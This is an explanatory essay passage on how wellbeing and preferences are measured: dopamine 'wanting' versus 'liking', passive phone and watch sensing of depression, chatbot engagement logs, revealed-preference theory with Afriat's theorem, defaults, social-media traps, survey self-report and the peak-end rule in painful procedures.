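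Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, gave normal ratings to the taste of sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about such rewards. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small for them to feel. They said both buttons were worthless, and many insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

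According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive to drug cues, and the change can last for years. Wanting then grows while liking stays the same or declines. Someone in this state may go to great lengths for a drug they no longer enjoy and sincerely wish to give up, so their effort is a very poor measure of their enjoyment.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents Edmund Rolls's rival theory that a single specification of a goal in the brain explains both the work an animal does to reach it and the emotion the animal has when it does. This would be an efficient design for evolution to produce, which is a good reason to expect that people usually want what they like. The theory is less persuasive as an explanation of the dopamine-depleted rats, which reacted normally to sugar but did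 no work for it.

Another objection is that facial reactions may not measure liking. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* notes that rats whose forebrain has been disconnected, and infants born without most of theirs, also make the characteristic faces at sweet tastes. Unless they feel pleasure too, lip-licking can occur without it. This makes the ratings from Parkinson's patients important, because the patients were reporting how something tasted. Together with the animal work, these ratings are good evidence that how strongly something is pursued need not match how much it is enjoyed, though they don't show how often this happens outside addiction and brain disease.

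### Phones and watches

Phones and watches continuously record movement, location, screen use and sleep without any effort from the owner. In passive sensing, researchers train a model to predict people's answers to a depression questionnaire from these records. The idea has some clinical basis, because depression often disrupts sleep and makes people less active.

The 2026 meta-analysis *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* gives a pooled sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 93%, but small studies can easily mislead. A study of 50 people might collect thousands of weeks of data, and if weeks from the same person appear in both the training and test data, the model can score well by recognising that person's habits. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated data in which behaviour had no relation to the condition.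 An analysis that treated every week as independent evidence still found a "significant" relation in 70 to 80% of the simulations, when the error rate should have been 5%.

Alve then tested models on people whose data was not used in training. He measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen depressed person higher than a randomly chosen person without depression. Guessing gives 0.5. Wrist movement separated 23 patients from 32 healthy people with an AUROC of 0.93, and the result held when he excluded those in hospital. Phone data from 38 students reached only 0.64, which he could not distinguish from chance, and the model identified one of the seven depressed students.

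Telling patients from healthy people is easier than tracking how someone feels from hour to hour. In *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave watches to people with depression and asked them several times a day how they felt. They trained models on 195 people and tested them on 50 others. AUROC ranged from 0.51 for feeling happy to 0.59 for feeling energetic. The models did better than chance on 12 of the 15 questions, but by too little to be much use for predicting how one person feels at a given moment. The paper also cites earlier work on mood in which accuracy fell from 78.7% to 59.4% when the model had no data from the person whose mood it was predicting.

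Models also tend to perform worse on a new group of people. *GLOBEM Dataset* (2022) found that depression detection was significantly worse across datasets than within one. More recent language models have helped a little. In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether students' depression scores would improve, stay the same or worsen over at least 50 days. Always predicting "the same" was right for 45% of the 124 students in the larger test. Five conventional models, tested on students who were not in their training data, were right for 32 to 47%. A system that used GPT-5.4 to interpret each student's sleep, activity, movements and phone use reached 56% without any training examples. Like the conventional models, it also used each student's earlier questionnaire answers. For anxiety, it was right 45% of the time, against 42% for always giving the same answer.

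These results arise partly because the same behaviour means different things for different people. *PULSE* (2026) gives the example of 500 steps, which might be a normal day for one person and a sign of collapse in another. *Smartphone-Based Passive Sensing of Activity Levels and Behavioral Activation During Psychosocial Interventions* also points out that a phone left on the kitchen table produces the same record as a day in bed.

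Training a separate model for each person avoids some of this. Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, followed patients with recurrent depression for up to a year. They trained each model on at least 60 days of one patient's data, then tested it on later days. For 8 of the 11 patients with enough data, a simple linear model predicted daily symptoms better than the patient's own past average did. The average error shrank by between 0.05 and 1.23 points on a 20-point scale, so the improvement was very small for some patients. The most informative signals also differed from patient to patient. Each model needed months of the patient's own answers before it could make predictions, so this method supplements self-report rather than replacing it.

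### Engagement logs

Companies that run websites, apps and chatbots have far more behavioural data than any of these researchers. They commonly treat dwell time (the time someone spends on a page or video) as a sign of interest. A reply suggests the person found the exchange worth continuing, and a return visit suggests the product was useful last time.

Each of these readings is often right, but the same act can have several causes. Suppose four people each spend an hour with a chatbot. The first is enjoying an argument about history. The second meant to stop after ten minutes and couldn't. The third has asked about a refund six times without getting a clear answer. The fourth would rather talk to a friend but has nobody to call. Measured by time spent, all four are equally engaged. Message counts and return visits would not tell these cases apart either, since the person chasing a refund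 may send the most messages and all four may return the next day.

Details in the log can narrow down the causes. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same question is probably confused. A company can also run an experiment, such as switching off autoplay for a random half of its users. If their viewing time then falls sharply and few of them press play themselves, much of the earlier viewing was probably due to inertia. A lack of alternatives is harder to detect, because the log records only what people did with the product, not what else they could have done.

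*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) provides some evidence that the amount of use is a weak guide to harm. The study surveyed 114 American adults about problematic use of conversational AI, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. Problematic-use scores correlated at 0.44 with how often people used AI and at 0.69 with using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties. Frequency of use therefore accounted for about 19% of the variance in scores, and use for those purposes accounted for about 48%.

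The second figure probably overstates the difference, because the scale for problematic use includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which partly overlaps with emotional use. Participants also answered both sets of questions in the same survey, so the results don't show whether emotional use leads to problems or the other way round. They reported how often they used AI from memory, not from logs, and only 7 of the 114 scored above the midpoint for problematic use. Still, heavy use meant quite different things for different people in the sample, and many frequent users reported few problems.

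### When behaviour is better evidence than words

Behavioural measures are inexpensive to collect and continuous, and their defenders usually add that they are harder to fake than words. A watch can show that someone began sleeping badly in the second week of March, which they might not remember in June. But when enjoyment and compulsion produce the same hours of viewing, recording more hours does not help to tell them apart.

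Behaviour can correct what people say. The cocaine users were apparently sincere when they described their choices as evenly split, and only the count of button presses showed otherwise. Faking a pattern of movement for weeks would also take more work than ticking a false answer on a form, but that protection weakens when someone gains from the result. People whose insurer rewards them for walking have strapped their step counters to dogs, and a cheap program can produce thousands of clicks.

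Behaviour is most trustworthy when it has few plausible causes and the person has no reason to perform for the observer. It also helps if the observer can change the suspected cause and look again. A nurse who sees a patient grimace after surgery can give a painkiller and check whether the face relaxes within the hour. A video company that sees viewing time rise has many possible causes to rule out, and it earns more from the extra minutes whatever the cause.

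## Revealed preference: what choices under a budget show

Anyone who spends money or time on one thing gives up whatever else they could have used it for. Economists who study revealed preference use what people give up as evidence of what they prefer. If a woman buys a $90 coat when she could have had a $60 coat and a $30 train ticket, they infer that she preferred the $90 coat to the other two together. A log of how often she wears the coat would not show what she gave up for it.

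Economists had long explained purchases by assuming that people maximise utility, which nobody could observe. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson tried to derive the theory of demand from prices and purchases alone. Wong, in *New theory*, quotes his claim that the result "included all the elements of the previous analysis". Samuelson's key assumption was that a person's purchases do not contradict one another. Later work showed that people whose purchases are consistent in a slightly stronger sense behave exactly as if they were maximising utility. Samuelson had set out to replace utility theory, but in 1950 he welcomed this result as a vindication.

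### Contradictory purchases

Suppose a shopper spends $10 a day on apples and pears. On Monday apples cost $1 and pears $2. On Tuesday the prices are reversed.

| Prices | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: apples $1, pears $2 | $10 (bought) | $8 |
| Tuesday: apples $2, pears $1 | $8 | $10 (bought) |

On Monday the shopper could have bought the second bundle and had $2 left for more fruit, but bought the first. On Tuesday they could have bought the first but bought the second. If the shopper likes having more fruit, no fixed ranking of bundles can explain both purchases.

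Write x₁ for Monday's bundle, p₁ for Monday's prices and p₁·x₁ for what the bundle costs at those prices, which is (1 × 2) + (2 × 4) = 10. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that someone who buys one bundle when they could afford a different one never buys the second when they could afford the first:

if p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂, then p₂·x₁ > p₂·x₂

The shopper meets the condition on the left because 10 is at least 8. But on Tuesday, the first bundle cost $8 and the second cost $10.

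The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss a circle in which someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. A trader could in principle drain that person's money by selling them each bundle in turn. The generalised axiom covers such chains. Write x_i R x_j if the person bought x_i when they could afford x_j, or if a chain of purchases of this kind leads from x_i to x_j. The axiom is then:

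if x_i R x_j, then p_j·x_i ≥ p_j·x_j

If a person's purchases rank x_i at least as high as x_j, then x_i must not have been cheaper than x_j when the person bought x_j. Unlike the weak axiom, this version allows ties, so someone indifferent between two equally expensive bundles can buy either.

### Afriat's theorem and the efficiency index

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases is consistent with maximising some utility function exactly when it satisfies the generalised axiom. His proof turns the question into a search for numbers. Each purchase gets a utility level u and a positive number λ, roughly the value of an extra dollar at the time, and every pair of purchases must satisfy:

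u_j ≤ u_i + λ_i (p_i·x_j − p_i·x_i)

For the fruit shopper, Monday's purchase implies u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁, and Tuesday's implies u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Because λ₁ and λ₂ must be positive, the second bundle would have to be both worse and better than the first, so the two inequalities can't both hold.

If the shopper had bought 6 apples and 2 pears on Monday and 2 apples and 6 pears on Tuesday, each bundle would still have cost $10 on the day it was bought, but the other bundle would have cost $14 that day. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 now works. One utility function that fits is the smaller of a + 2b − 10 and 2a + b − 10, where a is the number of apples and b is the number of pears. No bundle within either day's budget scores above 0, and both purchases score exactly 0. Many other functions fit these two purchases equally well.

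The test is sometimes too easy to pass. A shopper whose income rises while prices stay the same can't fail it, because each new bundle was unaffordable before. A shopper can also fail it just because their preferences changed between purchases, which the theory assumes doesn't happen. The fruit shopper, for example, may have wanted pears on Monday to bake a tart.

Almost everyone slips occasionally, so economists usually report how badly a person fails the test. Afriat's efficiency index measures this as if the person had only a fraction e of the money they spent. On Monday, the shopper then counts as having rejected the second bundle only if 10e ≥ 8, and the condition for Tuesday is the same. The contradiction remains as long as e is above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, the rejected bundle costs the whole reduced budget, which counts as a tie under the axiom, so the index is 8/10 = 0.8. If Tuesday's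 choice reflects what the shopper really likes, then on Monday they spent $10 when $8 would have bought something they liked at least as much, so they wasted 20% of their money.

### How consistent people are

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) measured this index in 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times, and the exchange rate between the accounts varied, as the prices of the fruit did. At the end, the computer picked one decision and one of its two accounts at random, and the person received €0.25 for each point in that account.

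The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical person's contradictions. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier experiment, although they faced 50 decisions and so had more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, the index was 5.1 percentage points lower for older people than for younger ones, and 3.3 points lower for people on low incomes than on high incomes. The gaps for education and sex were about half the size of the age gap. All these gaps are small compared with the average shortfall of 12 points. The index depends on a person's worst contradiction, so one careless click can lower it a lot.

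The scores seem to reflect something outside the laboratory. When the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15 to 19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education and family structure. The link barely weakened when Choi and colleagues also allowed for household income from earlier years. They interpret it as a sign of general decision-making ability, but some other difference between these households could explain it.

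Consistent choices can still be bad ones. Someone who always puts every point into the first account gets a perfect consistency score of 1, but often buys points at the higher price when the other account is just as likely to pay out. To catch this, the team added a mirror image of each decision, with the prices and the person's choices swapped. Since the accounts are equally likely to pay, a sensible person should be equally happy with the original and swapped choices. With the mirror images included, the average index fell to 0.733. The fruit shopper's Tuesday is the mirror image of Monday, and on both days they bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive.

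### Turning choices into money

Economists often want to know how much someone values a thing as well as whether they prefer it. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get it, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to go without it.

People who name a price in a negotiation have a reason to exaggerate, so experimenters often use a procedure that removes that reason. A participant states the lowest payment for which she would give up an app for a month. The experimenter then draws an offer at random, and she gives up the app for that amount if it is at least her stated price. If the app is worth $50 to her, her best answer is $50. If she says $70 and the draw is $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she says $30 and the draw is $40, she gives up the app for $10 less than it is worth to her.

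Outside the laboratory, economists look for prices that already contain a trade-off. Suppose that a roofing job pays $1,000 a year more than similar work on the ground and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year. Ten thousand roofers together receive $10 million extra for one expected death, a figure that economists call the value of a statistical life:

$1,000 / 0.0001 = $10,000,000

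The calculation assumes that the roofers know the risk and could have taken the safer job. It also assumes that all the extra pay compensates them for danger, when some may be for working in the rain.

Money values are hard to compare between people because a dollar matters more to someone who has few of them. Suppose, for illustration, that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, and that a medicine would add 0.1 to anyone's well-being. A person with wealth W would pay at most the amount w that leaves them as well off as before:

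ln(W − w) + 0.1 = ln W, so w = W(1 − e^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.095W

Someone with $1,000 would pay about $95 for the medicine, and someone with $100,000 would pay about $9,500. The medicine does both people the same good, but adding up the dollars makes the rich person's benefit look a hundred times larger. Similarly, poor roofers may accept only a little extra pay for dangerous work because they need the cash.

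Some economists correct for this by giving more weight to each dollar a poor person would pay. That is reasonable, but the weights depend on comparing how much a dollar matters to different people, and the zero-one rule did not provide a convincing way to do that from choices alone.

### False beliefs

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives the example of American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Many are injured and some die. Nobody concludes that they preferred the accident to a short wait on the pavement. They know which side the British drive on but fail to use that knowledge when they cross.

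An economist can answer that people choose what they believe is best, but that in these cases the belief was wrong. This preserves the assumption that people act on their preferences, but it makes the preferences harder to infer. A man who buys a $30 bottle of useless vitamins may think they prevent colds, or he may enjoy the ritual of taking them, and the receipt is the same either way. A good test would be to give a random half of the buyers accurate information and see whether they stop buying, but the researcher has to know first that the vitamins are useless.

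### Defaults

In the United States, many employers offer a 401(k), a retirement savings plan to which both the employee and often the employer contribute. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large company that stopped requiring employees to sign up and instead enrolled them automatically unless they opted out. The plan's economic terms stayed the same, so a worker with a settled view about saving should have made the same choices either way.

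According to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, participation among new employees more than doubled. Many of them kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had picked, and some missed part of the employer's contribution as a result. Madrian and Shea found that few employees hired under the old rules had chosen that combination, so most people probably would not have picked it on a blank form.

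These employees may have been acting on their preferences. Some may have judged that filling in the form wasn't worth the effort. Madrian and Shea thought many employees also took the default as advice from the company, in which case it changed their beliefs about which plan was good. Both explanations are plausible, but an observer can't learn from either how much the employees wanted to save. The same person might well have saved nothing under one rule and something under the other. If employers made everyone fill in the form, the answers would at least reflect a decision.

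### Menus that change the meaning of a choice

The weak axiom assumes that adding an option to a menu doesn't change how a person ranks the options already there. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that this is often false for ordinary, sensible people. In one of his examples, a guest who would like an apple politely leaves the last one in the bowl, but would have taken one if there had been two. Judged by her choices alone, she prefers no apple when the bowl holds one and an apple when it holds two. In another example, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because he would have learned something about his host from the offer.

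These are thought experiments, so they don't show how often menus have this effect. But the guest's choices are hard to dismiss as mistakes, because she knows what she wants. The usual response is to describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts, and a guest can rank them differently without contradicting herself.

Bernheim and Rangel point out that this can go too far. If economists include every feature of a situation in the description of an option, each option is available only once, so no two choices can conflict, and none of them helps to predict or guide another. They suggest asking whether a feature would still matter if somebody else chose for the person. A red car is still red when a friend picks it. But a guest isn't being rude if her host hands her the last apple, so on this test the rudeness belongs to the act of choosing,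 and the host can ignore it and give her the apple.

### Self-control

People who scroll until late and regret it in the morning rank the same options differently at different times. An observer who sees only the late nights can't tell them from people who are content to stay up. One way to separate the two groups is to offer them an app blocker, since someone whose ranking stays the same has no reason to block an app they could just close.

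In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a randomised experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults, studying their use of six major social media platforms (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). People who were temporarily paid to use social media less were still using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the use is habit-forming. Letting people set limits on their own future screen time substantially reduced their use. Using a model that includes both habit and temptation, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on the model being right, and even if it is, more than two-thirds of the use has some other cause.

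Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy offered a very different account of addiction in 1988. Their rational addict knows that each cigarette will increase the craving for the next, takes this into account and smokes anyway, because smoking still seems to them the best plan overall. On this view, even heavy smoking reveals a preference. The theory predicts that smokers will cut down as soon as a government announces a tax rise, before it takes effect, and Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found evidence of this in 2001. But a smoker can plan ahead and still lack self-control. Other economists have also shown that the usual statistical test of the theory, when applied to total sales, can find signs of addiction to products that aren't addictive, such as milk.

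The screen-time experiment fits rational addiction poorly. Rational addicts would not ask for limits, and they would consider how today's use affects tomorrow's, which Allcott and colleagues' participants seemed not to do. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer offered a better defence of stable preferences in 2001, proposing that resisting temptation is itself unpleasant. Someone with stable preferences might then ask for a limit because they would rather spend an evening without the app than spend it successfully resisting the app. This probably describes some people. It is less convincing for those who don't anticipate their self-control problems, and the experiment suggested that people are partly unaware of theirs.

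### Choices that depend on what other people do

A student might use Instagram with full information and no trouble stopping, and still wish it didn't exist. If all her friends are on it, leaving means missing their plans. Her choice shows she prefers being on Instagram to being the only one off it, but not whether she would prefer a campus where nobody used it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, put these options to more than 1,000 American college students, using the random-offer procedure described above. They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to give up an app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked for the price if other participating students at the university had also been asked to quit for money. Finally, they asked students how much they valued having all participants at their university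 quit, themselves included. The researchers said this would happen if they could recruit two-thirds of the students there.

| Average among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment required to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment required when others had been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

The first row is the usual measure of what a free app is worth to its users, and earlier researchers found similar values when they paid people to leave Facebook. The last row has the opposite sign, and 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to quit together.

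The difference between the rows gives a rough price for being left out. The value of using the app when others do equals the value of being a user compared with a world without the app, minus the value of being a non-user while others use it. For TikTok this gives 55 = −24 − (−79), so the average user valued four weeks as the only one off TikTok at about $79 less than four weeks in which nobody on campus had it. The true figure could be higher, since many people outside the campus would still have used the app.

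The apps seem to make some people who don't use them worse off too. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of those who didn't use TikTok and 56% of those who didn't use Instagram would have paid for users to leave together. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist.

Students in the same experiment put a high positive value on the existence of map apps, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies doesn't explain the results. But the sample was far from typical. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually fed up with social media. The share of users in a trap is also uncertain. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, while 60% would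 have paid for a joint month off. For Instagram, the figures were 57% and 46%. The answers needn't match, because a four-week break is different from a permanent end, but it would be unwise to rely on any one of these percentages.

Choices can still reveal preferences, since the researchers found the trap by offering people a choice, but ordinary life rarely offers that one. People can usually choose only whether to leave a product by themselves, and the payment they would demand for doing so is weak evidence of whether they are glad the product exists. The appeal of the alternatives also depends on whether others leave too. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps much more when a proposed ban would remove everyone from TikTok than when they would be leaving by themselves.

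### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel wanted to keep choice as the basis for judging what is good for people, without pretending that choices never conflict. They separate the options on offer from what they call ancillary conditions, such as which option is the default or what time of day it is. These conditions can affect what a person chooses, but they shouldn't affect anyone's judgement of which option is better for them. One option then counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available:

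x P* y if, under every condition in which x is available, the person does not choose y

If someone picks the same pension plan whatever the default, P* ranks that plan above the rejected ones, but it leaves the plans unranked if they pick whichever one is the default. The relation never contradicts a choice that the person makes consistently, and its rankings never form a cycle. It gives nearly the same answers as the standard theory when people's inconsistencies are small, but may rank hardly anything when they are large.

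To draw more conclusions from it, Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard a choice when the person misunderstood the options because of inattention, bad memory or a false forecast. If economists discard the visitors' steps into the road, what the visitors do when they notice the traffic shows that they would rather wait. Bernheim and Rangel apply the same reasoning to addiction. They argue that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when drug cues are present, so economists should look at what addicts choose in advance, away from those cues. This fits the evidence that cues can make people want a drug that they no longer enjoy.

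But someone has to decide which choices are suspect, and that requires information beyond the choices themselves. Suppose a man picks one option when he hears both described aloud and another when he has to read part of the description. If the room was dark, we would trust the first choice, but we can't learn about the lighting from his choices. Bernheim and Rangel accept this and call for evidence from psychology and neuroscience, or a simple test of what the person knew. They consider this a mild change to the theory because the final ranking is still based on choices the person made. The change looks larger when most of a person's choices are suspect. For someone with dementia, they suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound, so the ranking depends heavily on an observer's view of who counts as similar.

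Lapses of self-control are harder to deal with than misunderstandings. The late-night scroller knows what the phone offers and what tomorrow will be like. In the morning she would choose sleep for that night, but at midnight she chooses the phone. Temptation may distort the midnight choice, or in the morning she may have forgotten how good it feels to unwind. Bernheim and Rangel don't think choice data can show which explanation is right. Asking her in advance which choice should count doesn't help, because her answer is another choice made away from the temptation. Without outside evidence that she misjudged something, P* leaves the phone and the sleep unranked, even if she would say without hesitation which was better for her.

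### Gul and Pesendorfer's defence

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Gul and Pesendorfer argue that most of these complaints misunderstand what economists use preferences for, which is predicting choices from other choices. A utility function summarises what someone would choose. It isn't meant to describe pleasure or brain activity, so evidence about either can't show that it is wrong. On this account, when economists say a change improves someone's welfare, they mean only that the person would choose it. Gul and Pesendorfer think helping people to want better things is a job for therapists rather than economists.

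Bernheim also defines welfare directly in terms of choice instead of well-being, and traces the idea to the origins of revealed preference. One attraction of this definition is that it respects people's authority over their own lives. A man who gives up a well-paid job to care for his father may be less happy and more tired, but it would be presumptuous to tell him he chose wrongly.

Gul and Pesendorfer's definition successfully defends the theory's logic, but it is less helpful to people who use the results. A transport ministry that decides where to build a road by adding up people's willingness to pay treats the total as a measure of how much good the road will do. Under the definition, the total shows only what people would give up to have the road, and they might have been wrong about how much they would use it.

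## Self-report: what people say when asked

A year after the road opens, the ministry could ask residents whether it has made their lives better. Survey researchers usually divide the process of answering such a question into four steps. The resident has to understand the question, recall something relevant, form a judgement and fit it to one of the available answers. Errors can occur at every step, and a researcher who sees only the final answer can't easily tell where they occurred.

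### From question to answer

Understanding is harder than it looks, because a question about life in general leaves open which years and which people count. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean*, put common well-being questions to about 3,000 American adults online, then asked them what they'd had in mind. They describe an answer as a weighted sum:

answer = Σ_t Σ_k δ_t λ_k u_kt

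Here u_kt is how well things go for person k in period t, δ_t is the weight the respondent gives that period, and λ_k is the weight they give that person. A respondent who puts all the weight on themselves and the present is reporting how their life is going now, while one who spreads it over every year is judging a whole life.

When answering standard questions about happiness and life satisfaction, respondents gave the most weight to the present, some to the past and a little to the future. They considered themselves most and their immediate family next. A question about happiness yesterday came closest to a pure report of the present. Asking about "family" instead of "personal" well-being shifted a lot of weight onto the family. These weights are uncertain because people may not know how they arrive at an answer. However, the weights they gave to different parts of life correlated with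 the trade-offs people made in earlier studies of hypothetical choices, which suggests they weren't making them up.

Recall relies on shortcuts. A woman asked in a survey how well she slept last month probably thinks of a few recent or memorable nights and extrapolates, rather than going through all thirty. To judge whether she slept well, she also needs a standard, such as how she slept in her twenties or how her sister sleeps.

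When people are asked to rate their life satisfaction, it isn't obvious what the numbers mean. In *What we talk about when we talk about life satisfaction*, Griffes (2019) considers what a 10 could stand for. If it means the most satisfying life a person can imagine, it depends on their imagination. He suspects that in practice people mean the best their own life could be, judging by how it has gone so far and by similar lives. Someone could then give a 10, discover a much better way to live and have no higher number to report.

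### Moments, memories, lives and wants

Self-reports also differ in what they are about.

| Kind of report | Typical question | Closest target |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary | How happy do you feel right now? | Experienced utility |
| Retrospective | How painful was the procedure overall? | Remembered experience |
| Life evaluation | Where are you on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best)? | Considered judgement |
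| Stated want | Would you like to go to sleep earlier? | Preference |

Researchers collect momentary reports by experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people at random times to rate how they feel. Answering requires almost no memory, but people tend to ignore the phone when they are driving or in the middle of an argument, so some kinds of moment are missing from the data.

Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues introduced the day reconstruction method in 2004 to avoid the interruptions. People divide the previous day into episodes, like scenes in a film, and record how long each one lasted and how they felt. The researcher then weights each rating r by the length h of its episode:

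average feeling = Σ h_i r_i / Σ h_i

If someone rates two hours of scrolling at 3 and half an hour with a friend at 6, the average weighted by time is (2 × 3 + 0.5 × 6) / 2.5 = 3.6. Someone who judged the evening as a whole might think mostly of the friend. The ratings still depend on memory, but only of the day before.

People may say they want things that don't concern their own state. A father, for example, may want his daughter to finish school whether or not it makes him happier.

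### Evidence that the answers carry information

One way to check whether people are answering at random is to ask them the same questions twice. In 2008 Alan Krueger and David Schkade published a study of 229 women who had answered the same well-being questions two weeks apart. The correlations between the two sets of answers were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, for life satisfaction as well as for feelings reported by day reconstruction. Correlations of this size are low for judging an individual but adequate for comparing large groups.

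Answers also agree with other evidence. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, cite work showing that people who smile more in their Facebook photos report higher well-being about two years later. They also cite a comparison of American states in which the ranking by adjusted life satisfaction correlated with a ranking based on objective data. They find correlations with brain activity or hormones less convincing, which, like the brain signature for pain, depend on already trusting the reports.

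Kaiser and Oswald tested self-reports against what people did next. They used surveys that had followed people for up to 34 years in Germany, 25 in Britain and 20 in Australia, with roughly 700,000 observations. Each year people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health. The researchers then checked whether the same people moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital the following year. The lower the rating, the more likely they were to do so, and each point on the scale changed the likelihood by a fairly similar amount. According to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*, people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had about a 10% chance of quitting.

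Kaiser and Oswald also compared the single rating with a set of objective facts, including income, education, marital status and number of children. The rating predicted better in 9 of 12 comparisons, though often by very little. For moving house in Germany, the model with the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the objective facts explained 8.9%. The rating had its largest relative advantage for British job changes, at 4.4% against 2.0%. The objective facts predicted hospital visits better in Britain and Australia.

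This is strong evidence that the numbers mean something. It is weaker evidence that they can be compared between people, because the main analyses compare each person with themselves in other years. Since leaving a job is a choice, the result mostly links satisfaction to decision utility. A worker might enjoy most of her days but still rate the job 3 and leave because it offers no prospect of advancement.

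### Memories of pain

In 1993, Kahneman and Barbara Fredrickson used short film clips with no plot to test whether retrospective reports reflect everything that happened, including how long it lasted, as they ought to. *From Experience to Memory* describes how viewers moved a slider to show their feelings while they watched, then rated the clip as a whole. The best predictors of the overall rating were the most intense moment and the last few moments, a pattern now called the peak-end rule. The length of an experience seems to matter much less, which psychologists call duration neglect. Duration neglect also appeared in a cold-water experiment by Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*.

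Two imaginary procedures show why this matters. The first causes pain of 6 out of 10 for ten minutes. The second is identical but continues for five more minutes at a pain of 2.

| | Shorter | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain (pain × minutes) | 60 | 70 |
| Average pain | 6 | 4.7 |
| Average of peak and end | 6 | 4 |

The longer procedure includes all the pain of the shorter one and adds some more, but a patient whose memory follows the peak-end rule will remember it as better. A hospital that judged its doctors by patients' ratings afterwards would reward them for adding the five minutes.

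Redelmeier and Kahneman looked for the same pattern in hospital patients in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (1996). They studied 154 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up hard deposits such as kidney stones. Patients reported their pain every minute and later judged the total. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but patients didn't remember the long ones as especially bad. Their judgements correlated strongly with the worst pain and with the pain of the last three minutes.

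Correlations like these can't show that changing the end of a procedure changes the memory. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman therefore ran a randomised trial with 682 patients (*Memories of colonoscopy*, 2003). For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is uncomfortable but much less painful than the rest of the examination. Staff opened the envelope with each patient's assignment only in the final stage, so the assignment couldn't influence the earlier part of the examination. They never told patients which group they were in.

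| | Standard | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the final three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration (minutes) | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |

The gentler ending improved the memory of the procedure by about 10%. Contrary to the usual account of this experiment, the extended group didn't suffer more in total. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 97 for the extended group and 99 for the standard group. The totals are close because the extension added less than a minute to the average procedure, and the extended group happened to have slightly less pain earlier on.

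The trial also doesn't support a strict peak-end rule. Remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst pain, 0.33 with the final pain and 0.10 with duration. Most patients had received midazolam, a sedative that impairs memory, but duration mattered just as little for those who had no drugs. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports something similar for a demanding mental task, where the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict remembered discomfort but the total did not. So people seem to neglect duration, but the peak and the end are only part of what they remember.

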